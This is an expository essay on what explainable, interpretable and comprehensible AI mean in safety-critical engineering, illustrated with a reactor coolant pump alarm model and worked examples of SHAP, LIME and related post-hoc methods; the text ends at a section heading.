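# Comprehensible AI: the demand for both explainability and interpretability in high-stakes engineering

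## What is being asked for, and the ideas it rests on

Comprehensible AI is artificial intelligence that is both explainable and interpretable. Panczyk, Erdem and Radaideh (2025), three nuclear engineers at the University of Michigan, argued in *Opening the Black-Box* that industries where public safety is at stake need machine-learning models with both qualities. They defined explainability as a person's ability to give reasons why a model reached a conclusion, and interpretability as a person's ability to reproduce how the model reached it. They took the term "comprehensible" from earlier authors and treated it as the name of an aim more than an achievement.

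Panczyk and colleagues want both explainability and interpretability because a machine-learning model can be wrong, and its users usually cannot see how it got from the data to the answer. Blind trust may be enough when little depends on the answer, but they would not extend it to a reactor. In their reading of the literature, people in sensitive industries mostly settle for one of the two. Some choose a simple model they can follow, which may be less accurate, and others keep a complicated model and add an explanation afterwards that they consider good enough. Panczyk and colleagues tried to get both from a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, a recent kind of neural network that its builders can turn into an equation after training. Other authors use "explainable" and "interpretable" differently, or as synonyms, so the plain questions of why and how are a safer guide than the terms.

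### A pump and its alarm

A reactor coolant pump drives coolant through a nuclear reactor to carry heat away. Suppose a plant's model takes three readings from such a pump (temperature, vibration and coolant level) and raises an alarm when the pump seems to be failing. This model is invented, but plants do monitor their pumps in much this way. *Towards Open-Set Fault Diagnosis for Reactor Coolant Pumps under Unknown Fault Conditions* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gathers vibration signals from accelerometers and from displacement sensors that do not touch the shaft. The shaft's movements in two directions, plotted against each other, trace an orbit, which is a circle if the shaft is balanced and an ellipse or a distorted loop if something is wrong. *An Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Method for Nuclear Reactor Coolant Pumps* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead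 uses about 22,400 hours of pressure readings from a pump's mechanical seal, where a slow fall can mean a leak.

The alarm in the example comes from a trained model, so nobody wrote the rule for raising it. The developers chose a general form with many adjustable numbers, supplied past readings, and ran a procedure that adjusted the numbers until the outputs fitted the records. The result is a function from readings to "alarm" or "no alarm". Each of the three readings is an input feature, a quantity the model takes in.

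If the developers chose a large neural network, the plant now has a black box, a model whose workings its users cannot see, or cannot follow because they are too complicated. Sometimes the seller keeps the details secret. With neural networks, the more common problem is that full access does not help much, since a person can read every number in the network without understanding how it reaches its output. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), safety researchers at the University of York, add in their overview *Artificial intelligence explainability* that a model's structure may not match the features a human would use to make the same decision, so the model would be hard to interpret even if someone could inspect it.

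One remedy is to leave the network as it is and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's outputs that a separate method produces after training. For the pump, such a method might change each reading in turn, record how the output moves, and report that vibration did most to set off the alarm. The other remedy is to use a readable model from the start, one simple or structured enough for a person to follow directly. It might be a small decision tree: if vibration is above one limit and coolant level is below another, raise the alarm. Panczyk and colleagues count equations, linear regressions and decision trees as perfectly interpretable, because anyone with the inputs can redo the calculation and see every step. They also allow for a diluted sort of interpretability, where a person can follow the first few transformations and then loses the thread. (A tree with thousands of branches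 would pass their test on paper and still defeat most readers, which is why size matters too.)

An engineer at the plant who knew why the model raised this alarm would know which readings set it off, and so where to send a technician first. The engineer would learn the rule that turns readings into alarms by knowing how the model works, and could then work out by hand what it would do with readings nobody has seen yet.

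Either question can concern one output or all of them. A local account covers a single output, and a global account covers the model's behaviour over all its inputs. It is easy to assume that "why" is always local and "how" always global, but all four combinations exist:

| | One alarm (local) | The whole model (global) |
|---|---|---|
| **Why** | Vibration did most to set off this morning's alarm | Vibration matters more than temperature across all the readings |
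| **How** | The steps from this morning's three readings to the alarm | The complete rule, for any three readings |

An explanation can also be wrong. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. It is rarely a concern with a readable model, which serves as its own explanation. A post-hoc method can misrepresent the model, and McDermid and colleagues caution that such methods are often approximations that give partial and selective information. They add that presenting an explanation as more rigorous than it is will encourage unjustified trust. If the method attributes a prediction to vibration when the model responded to temperature, the technician will start by investigating the wrong signal.

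An explanation can be faithful to the model and still be wrong about the pump. Suppose coolant level hardly changed in the training records, so the trained model ignores it. A faithful explanation would give coolant level no importance, even though it matters a great deal to the pump. Panczyk and colleagues note that importance scores of this kind measure how much a feature influences the model's predictions, whatever its physical significance.

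### What makes engineering high-stakes

Failures in a well-run plant are rare, but a few are grave. Wang and colleagues cite more than 100 documented shutdowns and maintenance events that followed from anomalies in coolant pumps, and mention mainly the financial burden. In a review of pump faults in nuclear plants, Wang (2026) lists worn bearings, failed seals and cavitation (vapour bubbles forming and collapsing at the impeller) as the most frequent hidden defects, accounting for more than 80% of such damage in some operating data. If undetected, these defects can grow into severe failures under extreme conditions, weaken the cooling of the primary system and cause a loss-of-coolant accident.

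This rarity makes the model harder to build and to judge. Because plants inspect and maintain their equipment strictly, their records contain long stretches of normal running and very few faults, some of them unlabelled. Kim and colleagues considered field data so hard to collect, and so imbalanced, that they used simulated vibrations and data from a laboratory test rig. They also explain that an ordinary classifier assigns a fault absent from its training data to one of the conditions it already has, possibly with a high probability. It could label a pump with an unfamiliar defect as normal with high confidence. A good score on past data is therefore weakest as evidence about the cases engineers worry about, which is much of the reason for examining the model as well as its score.

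Engineers also know a good deal about a machine before they train a model of it, because the machine obeys physical laws. In water-cooled reactors, for example, a serious safety concern is critical heat flux, the condition in which a layer of vapour forms between a heated surface and the boiling liquid around it, and heat transfer drops sharply. A model that predicts critical heat flux from pressure, flow and channel dimensions should respond to those inputs in ways that thermal physics allows. Engineers can check this only if they can see something of the relation the model has learned.

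A similar concern arises when engineers train a fast model to imitate a slow, physics-based simulation. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls replacing the physics-based model altogether "another step away from reality", and wants the applicant to identify, document and mitigate the extra uncertainty.

Accuracy figures can hide such differences. McDermid and colleagues describe two neural networks that predicted when intensive-care patients were ready to come off a ventilator. One was right 86.5% of the time and the other 87.1%. The researchers then computed attributions, numbers for how much each input contributed to the output. By this measure, the slightly less accurate network relied more on inputs a clinician would normally consider, such as the depth of a patient's breaths and the ventilator's mode of operation, while the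 other relied more on age and gender. A regulator would have quite different questions about each network, despite their similar accuracy. The contrast could mislead, though, if the attributions did not reflect how the networks actually used their inputs.

Someone must then sign the design, and in the United States a licensed engineer may seal it only if they were in "responsible charge" of the work. *Responsible Charge*, a statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers, requires the engineer to make the engineering decisions or direct the people who make them. Reviewing finished drawings is not enough. In 2025, the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors extended this principle to AI in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, which require an engineer to be able to answer questions about the decisions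 behind the work and to be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program".

That sounds much like the test of interpretability that Panczyk and colleagues use, but their test requires that a person be able to retrace the model's own steps. An engineer could arguably meet the Board's wording by reaching the same answer through a standard hand calculation, without learning how the model got there. The duty to sign gives an engineer a strong reason to understand the result and a somewhat weaker reason to understand the model.

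### Who wants to know, and what for

McDermid and colleagues list eight classes of people who may want an explanation, from patients to insurers, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) also mentions technicians. For a safety-critical machine, the main ones are the developer, the certifier, the operator and the accident investigator, who want different things at different times. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a framework for explanation methods, points out that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post-hoc account automatically meets the recipient's need.

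The developer wants to find the model's faults before it goes into service. In *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from a University of York programme on the safety of autonomous systems, Ward says that developers mainly need a global view, so that they can predict when the model will go wrong and correct it. (Ward uses "interpretability" to cover both why and how.) Developers also need local accounts for unusual edge cases. A global view can also expose gaps in the training data. Finding that the pump model ignores coolant level would be an example.

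The certifier decides whether the plant may use the model. With conventional software, engineers define each safety requirement, carry it through design into code, and verify it along the way, which gives the certifier a trail to follow. A trained model has no comparable trail. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities, acknowledged that learned behaviour may be difficult to describe fully through requirements passed down in this way. McDermid and colleagues therefore match the regulator with global explanations before deployment. The methods they suggest include readable models and adversarial examples, which are small deliberate changes to an input that make a model err. EASA's 2024 concept paper uses "explainability" to cover both why and how. Under that paper, explanations for engineers and authorities should help to establish the link between input and output,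 detect remaining bias, and show that the model has no unintended behaviours.

When an alarm sounds, the operator must decide whether to act on it. A global account is little help with that decision. The operator needs a local, immediate explanation, often one that makes a comparison, such as why the alarm is sounding now when vibration was just as high yesterday and nothing happened. McDermid and colleagues cite research in which people preferred explanations that draw such contrasts. Wang and colleagues complain that deep neural networks leave operators unable to judge whether a detection is reliable, and that the resulting distrust or misunderstanding could harm the plant's safety.

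However, more explanation is not always better for this person. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) cautions that too much detail could overload operators and delay their decisions at a critical moment. It proposes asking the people concerned how much detail is right. In earlier work, the same researchers presented 16 stakeholders with scenarios from safety-critical nuclear settings and asked what information they would want. The sample is small, and what people ask for in a scenario may differ from what helps them in a control room. McDermid and colleagues suspect that explanations given on the spot would be of little practical use to the driver of an automated car.

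The accident investigator comes last and has more time. Ward assigns investigators a local explanation, since they need to find out why the system made a particular decision. McDermid and colleagues give them global explanations as well. This seems right, because an investigator who knows which reading caused the pump model's error on the day still has to find out whether it would cause the error again. Both kinds of explanation depend on what the plant or aircraft recorded, so EASA wants recordings complete enough to reconstruct, in order, the system's inputs, outputs and interactions with the user before the accident. EASA has in mind official safety investigations, which aim to prevent future accidents and leave individual responsibility to others.

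## Competing definitions of why, how and comprehensible

An operator, a certifier and an accident investigator could each ask for an "explainable" model, mean different things by it, and find a published definition that supports their meaning. The same is true of "interpretable". Researchers have sometimes introduced a third term, "comprehensible", to resolve the confusion, but it now has at least four meanings.

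### Where "comprehensible" came from

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, by Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, describes the weak, strong and ultra-strong criteria for machine learning that Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed in 1988. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also express what it has learned in symbolic form, such as logical rules. An ultra-strong system must teach a person what it has learned, so that they do better at the task than they would have by studying the data alone.

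Most neural networks for the coolant pump would meet the weak criterion, and a small decision tree would meet the strong one. The tree would meet the ultra-strong criterion only if engineers who had read it could then sort new pump readings more accurately than engineers who had only studied the old records.

Safety was part of Michie's motive. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988), a report for the US Army, called for machines to produce rules that both computers and human brains could interpret. It warned that automating socially critical functions, such as air-traffic control and nuclear accident warning, would be dangerous without such rules.

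A rule can consist of symbols and still be hard to read. Michie and Hayes-Michie describe a program called CIGOL that learned which chess positions are illegal. It built a rule from two positions in which the kings stood diagonally next to each other. The rule contained a relation between row numbers that held for 4 and 5 and for 5 and 6. CIGOL labelled the relation "p39" and prompted the user for a better name. The user typed "adjacent", which made the rule readable to a chess player without changing its logic.

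Muggleton and colleagues later made comprehensibility measurable. They defined C(S, P), the comprehensibility of a program P to a group of people S, as the average accuracy with which those people can use P to classify new cases after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. In their trials, people who could not work out a relation from examples could apply it correctly once they had read the machine's definition. The score depends on S as well as P, so the same pump rule might score well with control engineers and badly with the plant's managers.

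Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, shared Michie's interest in symbols but did not require them to state what the machine had learned. They had searched ten years of conference proceedings for words such as "explain" and found that authors sometimes used them for a system's mechanism and sometimes for the link between a particular input and its output, so they separated the two. In an interpretable system, the user can study and understand the mathematics that turns inputs into outputs. A comprehensible system can be completely opaque, but it outputs symbols, usually words or pictures, along with its answer, and the user works out how the input and the answer are related. For example, an image model might name objects in a photograph that a viewer would recognise as often found in a factory.

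Doran and colleagues think both kinds of system are worth having because different users need different things. They use the analogy of a doctor explaining a diagnosis. A patient hears about a few high-level indicators from the tests, which is enough to make sense of the diagnosis, while a colleague can follow the technical reasoning from symptoms and results to the conclusion.

Doran and colleagues also argue that readable rules "merely shed light into how, not why, decisions are made". Explaining why requires a line of reasoning, which neither interpretable nor comprehensible systems supply. Users must construct it themselves, and two analysts with different background knowledge may reach different explanations. Doran and colleagues therefore propose a further class of "truly explainable" systems, which would combine the symbols with a store of knowledge about the subject and produce the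 reasoning themselves.

This notion of "why" is stricter than the one in the nuclear work. For Panczyk and colleagues, a score for each input's contribution helps to answer why. Doran and colleagues give a very similar measure, the relative importance of features in a regression, as an example of interpreting a model.

Schramm, Wehner and Schmid (2024), in *Comprehensible Artificial Intelligence on Knowledge Graphs*, gave "comprehensible" an even wider meaning. Their survey covers methods for knowledge graphs, which store facts as networks of linked items. They object that researchers use "explainable AI" both for complete models that people can follow and for separate techniques that cannot classify anything on their own. They call the first interpretable machine learning, keep "explainable AI" for the second, and use "comprehensible AI" to cover both. An explainable AI method, in this narrower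 sense, works from outside the model and leaves its inner reasoning opaque.

The papers share authors, so separate research communities are unlikely to explain these shifts. Besold co-wrote the Doran and Muggleton papers, and Schmid co-wrote the Muggleton paper and the survey.

### Either one, or both at once

Panczyk and colleagues credit the term "comprehensible AI" to a work on knowledge graphs, apparently the survey by Schramm and colleagues. But the survey's scheme does not require both explainability and interpretability, and the difference matters to anyone buying or approving a model.

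Under the survey's scheme, a model counts as comprehensible AI if it comes with a post-hoc explanation or if people can read it directly, whereas the joint demand requires both. A neural network for the pump with attributions attached has an explanation, but people can't read it directly, so it meets the survey's definition and fails the joint demand. A supplier could honestly sell it as comprehensible AI to a plant that had read Panczyk and colleagues and expected an equation.

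The joint demand has a weakness in its definition of explainability. Panczyk and colleagues hold that a model has some level of explainability if feature attribution is possible at all, "even if in post". But some common attribution methods, including the one they use, only require running the model on chosen inputs, which is possible with almost any model. Read literally, the explainability requirement therefore excludes almost nothing, so whether a model counts as comprehensible depends almost entirely on its interpretability.

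They do recognise higher levels of explainability, such as scores for the individual nodes and layers of a network, but their definition sets no minimum. To make the "why" half a meaningful requirement, a plant would have to add conditions, such as that the explanation be faithful and that its recipients can use it.

*Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) sets an even lower standard, counting a system as explainable if its output comes with an automatically generated text or other output that has "the syntactic form of an explanation". The definition helps separate explainability from interpretability, which the paper ties to low complexity. A model can be simple whether or not anything explains it. But the definition would be nearly worthless as a safety requirement, because a false explanation can have the same form.

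Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who objects to post-hoc explanation in high-stakes decisions, defines interpretability differently. She calls a model interpretable if its form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the subject, including physical constraints. A model could therefore qualify partly because its predictions always move in the direction that physics requires. Panczyk and colleagues would also ask whether a person could redo the calculation.

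### When "explain" means "say how"

Some American documents give the words nearly the opposite meanings. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "explanation" for a description of the mechanism that led to an output. Explanations tend to be technical and detailed, and suit people who need to debug or improve a system. An interpretation is what the output means to someone making a decision, given the system's purpose.

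Broniatowski takes the distinction from experimental psychology, which describes people as forming both a detailed representation of what they see and a simple "gist". For example, someone planning a day at the beach may look at a table of rainfall probabilities and remember only that there is essentially no chance of rain. The report applies the distinction to a car's "check engine" light. The explanation might be that the car's software detected irregularities in the fuel flow, while the interpretation, for the driver, is that the car needs to go to a mechanic.

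Broniatowski adds that an explanation is meant to replicate the decision in more detail, which is very close to what Panczyk and colleagues call interpretability. The reversal is not exact, though, because Panczyk and colleagues would probably also accept the irregular fuel flow as a reason why the light came on. Broniatowski's "explanation" therefore includes parts of both why and how. Broniatowski's "interpretation" answers a third question, more like "so what should I do?", which matters a great deal to an operator and which an equation or an attribution may leave open.

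NIST used much the same wording in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. As *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI* (2023) quotes it, explainability refers to "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation", and interpretability to what the output means in the context of the system's designed purpose. *Explainability in AI Policies* (2023) criticises the framework for giving only a coarse overview of the terms, pointing back to earlier NIST papers, and setting no specific requirements for particular users or contexts. An engineer who promises "explainability" under this framework is promising a representation of the system's mechanisms, which a table of attributions may not provide.

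ISO and IEC have since published a technical specification, TS 6254, whose title contains both words (ISO/IEC, 2025). It describes methods for meeting people's "explainability objectives" concerning the behaviours, outputs and results of models and systems. That scope is wide enough for both the Michigan usage and NIST's, so if a contract cited the specification by title, a supplier would not know which usage applied.

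European usage mixes the two. *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025), a review of the European Union's AI Act, makes transparency the umbrella term. Explainability means that people can at least learn why a system produced an output, even when they cannot understand how, which matches Panczyk and colleagues. For interpretability, however, the review follows the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group: a person can understand the system correctly and assign meanings to its outputs, which is much nearer to NIST. (Tim Miller, whose work on explanation draws on the social sciences, avoids the problem by treating the two words as equivalent.)

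| Source | Explainable | Interpretable | Comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muggleton and colleagues, after Michie | – | – | People can apply what the machine learned |
| Doran and colleagues | Supplies its own line of reasoning | Users can study the mathematics | Gives out symbols to reason with; may be opaque |
| Schramm and colleagues | A separate method relates inputs to outputs | People can follow the process by default | Either |
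| Panczyk and colleagues | People can say why | People can reproduce how | Both |
| Broniatowski | Describes the mechanism | Gives the output's meaning for a purpose | – |
| *Building Symbiotic AI* | People can learn why | People can assign meaning to outputs | – |

### Why the alarm sounded, and why the pump is failing

Authors who agree that an explanation should give the reason for an event can have different events in mind. For example, a car's "check engine" light came on because the software detected irregular fuel flow. Why the fuel flow is irregular is a separate question, which a mechanic has to answer.

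The same two questions apply to the coolant pump. The model raised its alarm because of the vibration reading, and the pump is vibrating because, say, a bearing has worn. Attributing the alarm to vibration would correctly explain the model's output, although the vibration is a symptom of the fault and not its cause. An operator who asks "why?" when the alarm sounds very likely wants to know about the bearing.

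As Panczyk and colleagues use the word, explainability covers why a model raised an alarm about a pump, but not what is happening in the pump's bearing. They remark that many researchers compute attributions hoping to understand the mechanisms behind their data, but get importance scores that "put little more than a small crack into the black-box". The scores also depend on which features the model includes. If the plant removed the temperature sensor and retrained the model, vibration might get a higher importance score even though the pump hadn't changed.

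Both branches in the survey by Schramm and colleagues also concern the model. One of their examples is an image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark that appeared on all the horse pictures. Someone who learned this would know exactly why the classifier labelled an image "horse" but would learn nothing about horses. The survey does list the discovery of unknown rules among the purposes of comprehensible AI, but an engineer would have to test such a rule against the machine before believing it.

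A reason can also sound right without describing the model or the event. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* gives the example of a self-driving car that justifies stopping for a pedestrian as lawful and safe. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain the mechanism that stopped the car. The "truly explainable" systems that Doran and colleagues want could have this problem too. A reasoning engine with extensive information about pumps might produce a sensible argument for the alarm, even though that argument played no part in the model's output.

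Michie's ultra-strong criterion comes closest to testing an explanation against reality, because it requires the person who learns from the machine to get better at the task. A rule that misdescribed pumps would not help an engineer sort new readings. But the engineer could sort them very well by vibration alone and never learn about the bearing, so even this criterion does not require a diagnosis, and neither do the other definitions. A requirement that a pump model "explain why" should therefore specify whether the model must explain the alarm or the fault, since checking each would take different evidence.

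### Two kinds of knowledge, or two depths of one

Panczyk and colleagues treat why and how as separate achievements, so it makes sense to ask for both. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the philosopher Páez disagrees, arguing that understanding a single decision is a local version of understanding the model that made it.

In this argument, someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the Earth, but has never thought about the mechanism, knows why the Earth is warming but does not understand why. They could not say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or after a volcanic eruption on the scale of Krakatoa in 1883, because answering such "what if" questions requires some grasp of how the atmosphere works. Similarly, an operator who has heard only that vibration set off the alarm knows why it sounded, but would need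 some grasp of how the model works to say whether it would still have sounded at a lower temperature.

One reply is that the operator could enter the lower temperature and see what the model does. Páez thinks this sort of tinkering supports only weak generalisations and can't replace reasoning from knowledge of the model. That seems too harsh for a small model. If each of the pump's three readings has 100 possible levels, a computer could run through all million combinations. With 13 such inputs there would be 10²⁶ combinations, and no plant will test more than a tiny fraction of them. Páez's point is therefore stronger for large models, which are the ones people most want explained.

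Páez does not require an explanation to be strictly true, though other philosophers do. They argue that someone who blames vandals for a house fire caused by faulty wiring does not understand why the house burned. Páez replies that an engineer can surely understand why a bridge collapsed by using Newtonian physics, even though it is strictly false. On this view, a simplified stand-in for a neural network can give real understanding if it fits the network well enough and its users know where it fails. The comparison somewhat overstates the case for the stand-in, because engineers know that Newtonian physics is accurate enough for bridges, whereas someone would have to measure each stand-in's error over the whole range in which the plant plans to use it.

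Páez does recognise one different kind of understanding, which concerns function. An alarm clock beeps because a circuit has closed, and also because its owner wanted to wake up at seven, and these explanations differ in kind rather than depth. Broniatowski similarly distinguishes the mechanism behind an output from what the output means for a purpose. Páez considers functional understanding too limited for explainable AI, because people who know only what a model is for and how its outputs vary with its inputs cannot tell whether the patterns it found in past data will hold in future, for example after a plant fits a new type of seal to its pumps.

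Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, focus on what a person can do rather than choosing between types and degrees of understanding. They group these abilities under six headings: recognising what an output refers to, assessing whether it is adequate, predicting outputs, intervening to change them, explaining them, and designing such a system. Under "explaining", however, they treat why and how as a matter of degree. Someone can partly explain a decision tree's output by naming the inputs that influenced it most. A complete explanation would also describe the tree's nodes, how they are organised, and how they interact to produce the result.

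But the six abilities do not always build on one another. Speith and colleagues note that people can learn to predict a system just by watching it, and that someone who lacks knowledge of the subject may be able to explain an output but not assess it. A data scientist might trace every branch of the pump tree without knowing whether an alarm at that vibration level is reasonable. The operator who has run the pump for twenty years may know whether the alarm is reasonable but be unable to trace how the tree produced it.

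*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of understanding, each of which can be shallow or deep. Comprehension is "knowing that". Enabledness is "knowing how", which here means a person's ability to do something and does not directly concern how a model works. One example is a short program that prints the song "99 Bottles". A learner with shallow enabledness could make the song start at 77, while one with deep comprehension would see how the loop's condition depends on the counter and might notice that the program prints "1 bottles". The two kinds usually grow together, and complex actions tend to require some comprehension.

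This distinction exposes a gap in the reproduction test that Panczyk and colleagues use for interpretability. The ability to reproduce an output may involve little understanding. A technician with a calculator could work through a forty-term equation without a mistake and still be unable to say which reading had pushed the result over the limit. The equation contains that information, but finding it takes further analysis.

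Understanding why a model gave an output takes some knowledge of how it works, so Páez is right that why and how differ partly in depth. But a person can retrace a model's steps without understanding why it gave that output, at least when there are many steps. There is therefore still a reason to ask for both kinds of understanding when the model is an equation, and engineers can also check the reasons they are offered against the equation.

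## Explaining a model's outputs after training

A neural network has no short equation that engineers can check an explanation against, so they have to rely on post-hoc methods. Most of these methods change the inputs and record how the output changes. They differ in which inputs they change, what values they substitute, and how they turn the results into an explanation.

A simplified version of the pump model makes the differences easier to see. Let T be 1 if the pump is hot and 0 otherwise, and let V be 1 if it is vibrating and 0 otherwise. The model computes a risk score, f = 2T + 3V + 4TV, so heat adds 2, vibration adds 3, and the two together add another 4. The alarm sounds when the score is 3 or more. This morning the pump is hot and vibrating, so the score is 9.

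### Sharing out the score

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings fairly among the players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats a model's inputs as the players. The calculation starts from a baseline, adds the inputs one at a time, and records how far each one moves the output.

Take the cool, still pump as the baseline, with a score of 0. If heat comes first, it adds 2 and vibration then adds 7. If vibration comes first, it adds 3 and heat then adds 6. The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders, which is 4 for heat and 5 for vibration. With M inputs, the value for input i is

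φᵢ = Σ [s! (M − s − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. S contains s inputs, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only those inputs have known values. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee called the resulting attributions SHAP values and proved that no other way of dividing the output among the inputs meets three conditions. The attributions and the baseline must add up to the output, an absent input must get an attribution of zero, and an input's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. The proof makes SHAP attractive for regulated work, but it concerns the fairness of the division and does not show that only one model could have produced the attributions.

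In fact they don't. Consider a second model, g = 4T + 5V, which has no joint effect:

| Pump | Score from f | Score from g |
|---|---|---|
| Cool and still | 0 | 0 |
| Hot and still | 2 | 4 |
| Cool and vibrating | 3 | 5 |
| Hot and vibrating | 9 | 9 |

Both models give this morning's pump a score of 9, with Shapley values of 4 and 5. If a technician stops the vibration while the pump is still hot, the score from f falls to 2 and the alarm stops, but the score from g falls only to 4 and the alarm keeps sounding. An engineer who had only the attributions could not have predicted which would happen, because two models can share the same "why" and still differ in "how" they compute the score.

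A SHAP explanation loses information partly because it contains fewer numbers than the model has possible outputs. A model with two on/off inputs has four possible outputs, while its SHAP explanation has three numbers, the baseline and two attributions. With 13 on/off inputs, there are 8,192 possible outputs and 14 numbers. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026), a survey for engineers, describes SHAP interaction values, which recover some of the lost information by measuring the joint effect of each pair of inputs. These values would distinguish f from g. But 13 inputs form 78 pairs, and pairwise values still leave out any effect that needs three inputs at once.

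The exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, since it needs an expected output for every combination of known and unknown inputs, and thirty inputs have more than a billion combinations. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP uses a sample of them. For each combination, it keeps the known inputs at their actual values, fills in the rest from background records, and runs the model. It then fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients estimate the SHAP values. A combination with s known inputs out of M gets the weight (M − 1) / [C × s × (M − s)], where C is the number of combinations of that size. The weights favour combinations with nearly all or nearly none of the inputs known. With 13 inputs, a combination with one known input gets about 460 times the weight of a combination with six. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) notes that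 the regression gives the exact values if it includes every combination.

### A straight line near one output

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains a black-box model's output for one input by fitting a simple model h, usually linear. It makes altered copies of the input, runs the black box on each, and fits h to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The fit minimises L(f, h, π) + Ω(h), where f is the black box, L is h's error in matching f, weighted by closeness π, and Ω penalises complexity in h. The coefficients of h are the explanation.

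Suppose LIME's weighting is so tight that the cool, still pump, the state furthest from this morning's, hardly counts. The line through the other three states is −4 + 6T + 7V, so LIME attributes 6 to heat and 7 to vibration, where SHAP attributed 4 and 5. Both are correct, because LIME's 6 is how far the score would fall if the pump cooled but kept vibrating, and SHAP's 4 is heat's share of the whole 9. If all four states count equally, LIME's coefficients are also 4 and 5, but its line gives this morning's score as 8 instead of 9.

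*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that Kernel SHAP is itself a local linear fit, with its own way of altering inputs and its own weights. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared these Shapley weights with LIME's usual ones and found that the two sets divide non-linear effects quite differently.

With tight weights, LIME would separate f from g, whose coefficients stay at 4 and 5. But the line is accurate only near this morning's readings (for a cool, still pump it gives −4, while the model gives 0), and it may not be very accurate even there. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) checked LIME's fit to a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. The line accounted for about 55% of the variation in the forest's nearby outputs in the median case, and less than half in a fifth of cases. Without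 this figure, readers of a list of LIME coefficients can't tell how much of the model's behaviour the line has missed.

### Averages and smallest changes

A partial dependence plot gives a global view of a model. To draw one for temperature, an analyst sets the temperature in every past record to the same value, leaves the other readings unchanged, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for each temperature value. If the pump was vibrating in half the records, the average score from f is 1.5 with the temperature set to cool in every record and 5.5 with it set to hot, a rise of 4. The plot for g also rises by 4. An individual conditional expectation plot, which has a separate curve for each record, shows the difference between the two models. For f, heat adds 2 to the score when the pump is still and 6 when it is vibrating.

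The averaging is a problem if hot pumps nearly always vibrate, because the analyst is then running the model on many hot, still pumps, which are rare in the records. Palar and colleagues recommend accumulated local effects for such data. This method divides the temperature range into short intervals. For each interval, it takes only the records that fall within it, calculates how much the output for each record changes between the two ends, and averages the changes. It then adds up the averages along the range. A pump recorded at 80 degrees might be tried at 78 and 82 but never at 20. The result is still an average, so it can hide that heat matters more when the pump vibrates.

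A counterfactual is the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. For f, that change is stopping the vibration. For g, the technician would have to both stop the vibration and cool the pump, because either symptom alone keeps the score above 3. An operator can use a counterfactual more easily than a pair of attributions, and in this example it also distinguishes the two models.

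A computer finds a counterfactual by searching for an input that is close to the original and gives the desired output. Palar and colleagues insist that engineers restrict the search to inputs that respect physical laws and manufacturing limits. For example, if one worn bearing causes both the pump's heat and its vibration, a counterfactual in which the pump is hot but does not vibrate may be physically impossible. They also warn that good counterfactuals are hard to generate near rare failures, where data are scarce. The search can miss a smaller change that would give the desired output, whereas logic-based methods can prove that certain readings guarantee an output.

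### What counts as a missing reading

All the SHAP values above use a cool, still pump as the baseline. For pumps that always run hot, a hot, still pump, with a score of 2, might be a more natural baseline. Vibration then gets all 7 remaining points and heat gets none, although the model and the alarm have not changed. Lundberg and Lee use the model's average output as the baseline, so the attributions depend on which records the analyst averages over. An attribution is therefore close to meaningless unless its baseline is stated. The choice of baseline can also be useful, since an operator could use yesterday's readings to find out why the alarm is sounding today when it was silent yesterday.

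(The hot, still baseline happens to separate f from g, since vibration gets 7 points from one and 5 from the other. Other pairs of models would then share their attributions instead.)

Correlated sensors make the problem worse. Suppose heat and vibration have always occurred together, and the model's output is 9V, where V is vibration, so it ignores temperature. To calculate temperature's contribution, SHAP needs the output for a pump whose temperature is known but whose vibration is not. One option is to fill in the vibration reading from all the records, whatever their temperature. Temperature then correctly gets zero credit, but the method has to run the model on pumps that are hot but not vibrating, a combination that has never occurred. The other option is to use only records with the same temperature. Hot pumps in the records all vibrate, so knowing that a pump is hot is enough to predict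 the output, and temperature gets half the credit even though the model ignores it.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by averaging the model's output over the missing inputs, given the known ones, then allowed an approximation that assumes the inputs are independent. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) points out that such assumptions seldom hold, and that running a model between or beyond its training examples can give unreliable results. It also cites a finding that TreeSHAP, a fast version for decision trees, can give a non-zero value to an input that doesn't affect the output.

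Palar and colleagues consider correlation less of a problem in design studies, where engineers choose the inputs to a simulation and can vary them separately, which they cannot do with the sensor readings from a running pump.

### Different methods, different models

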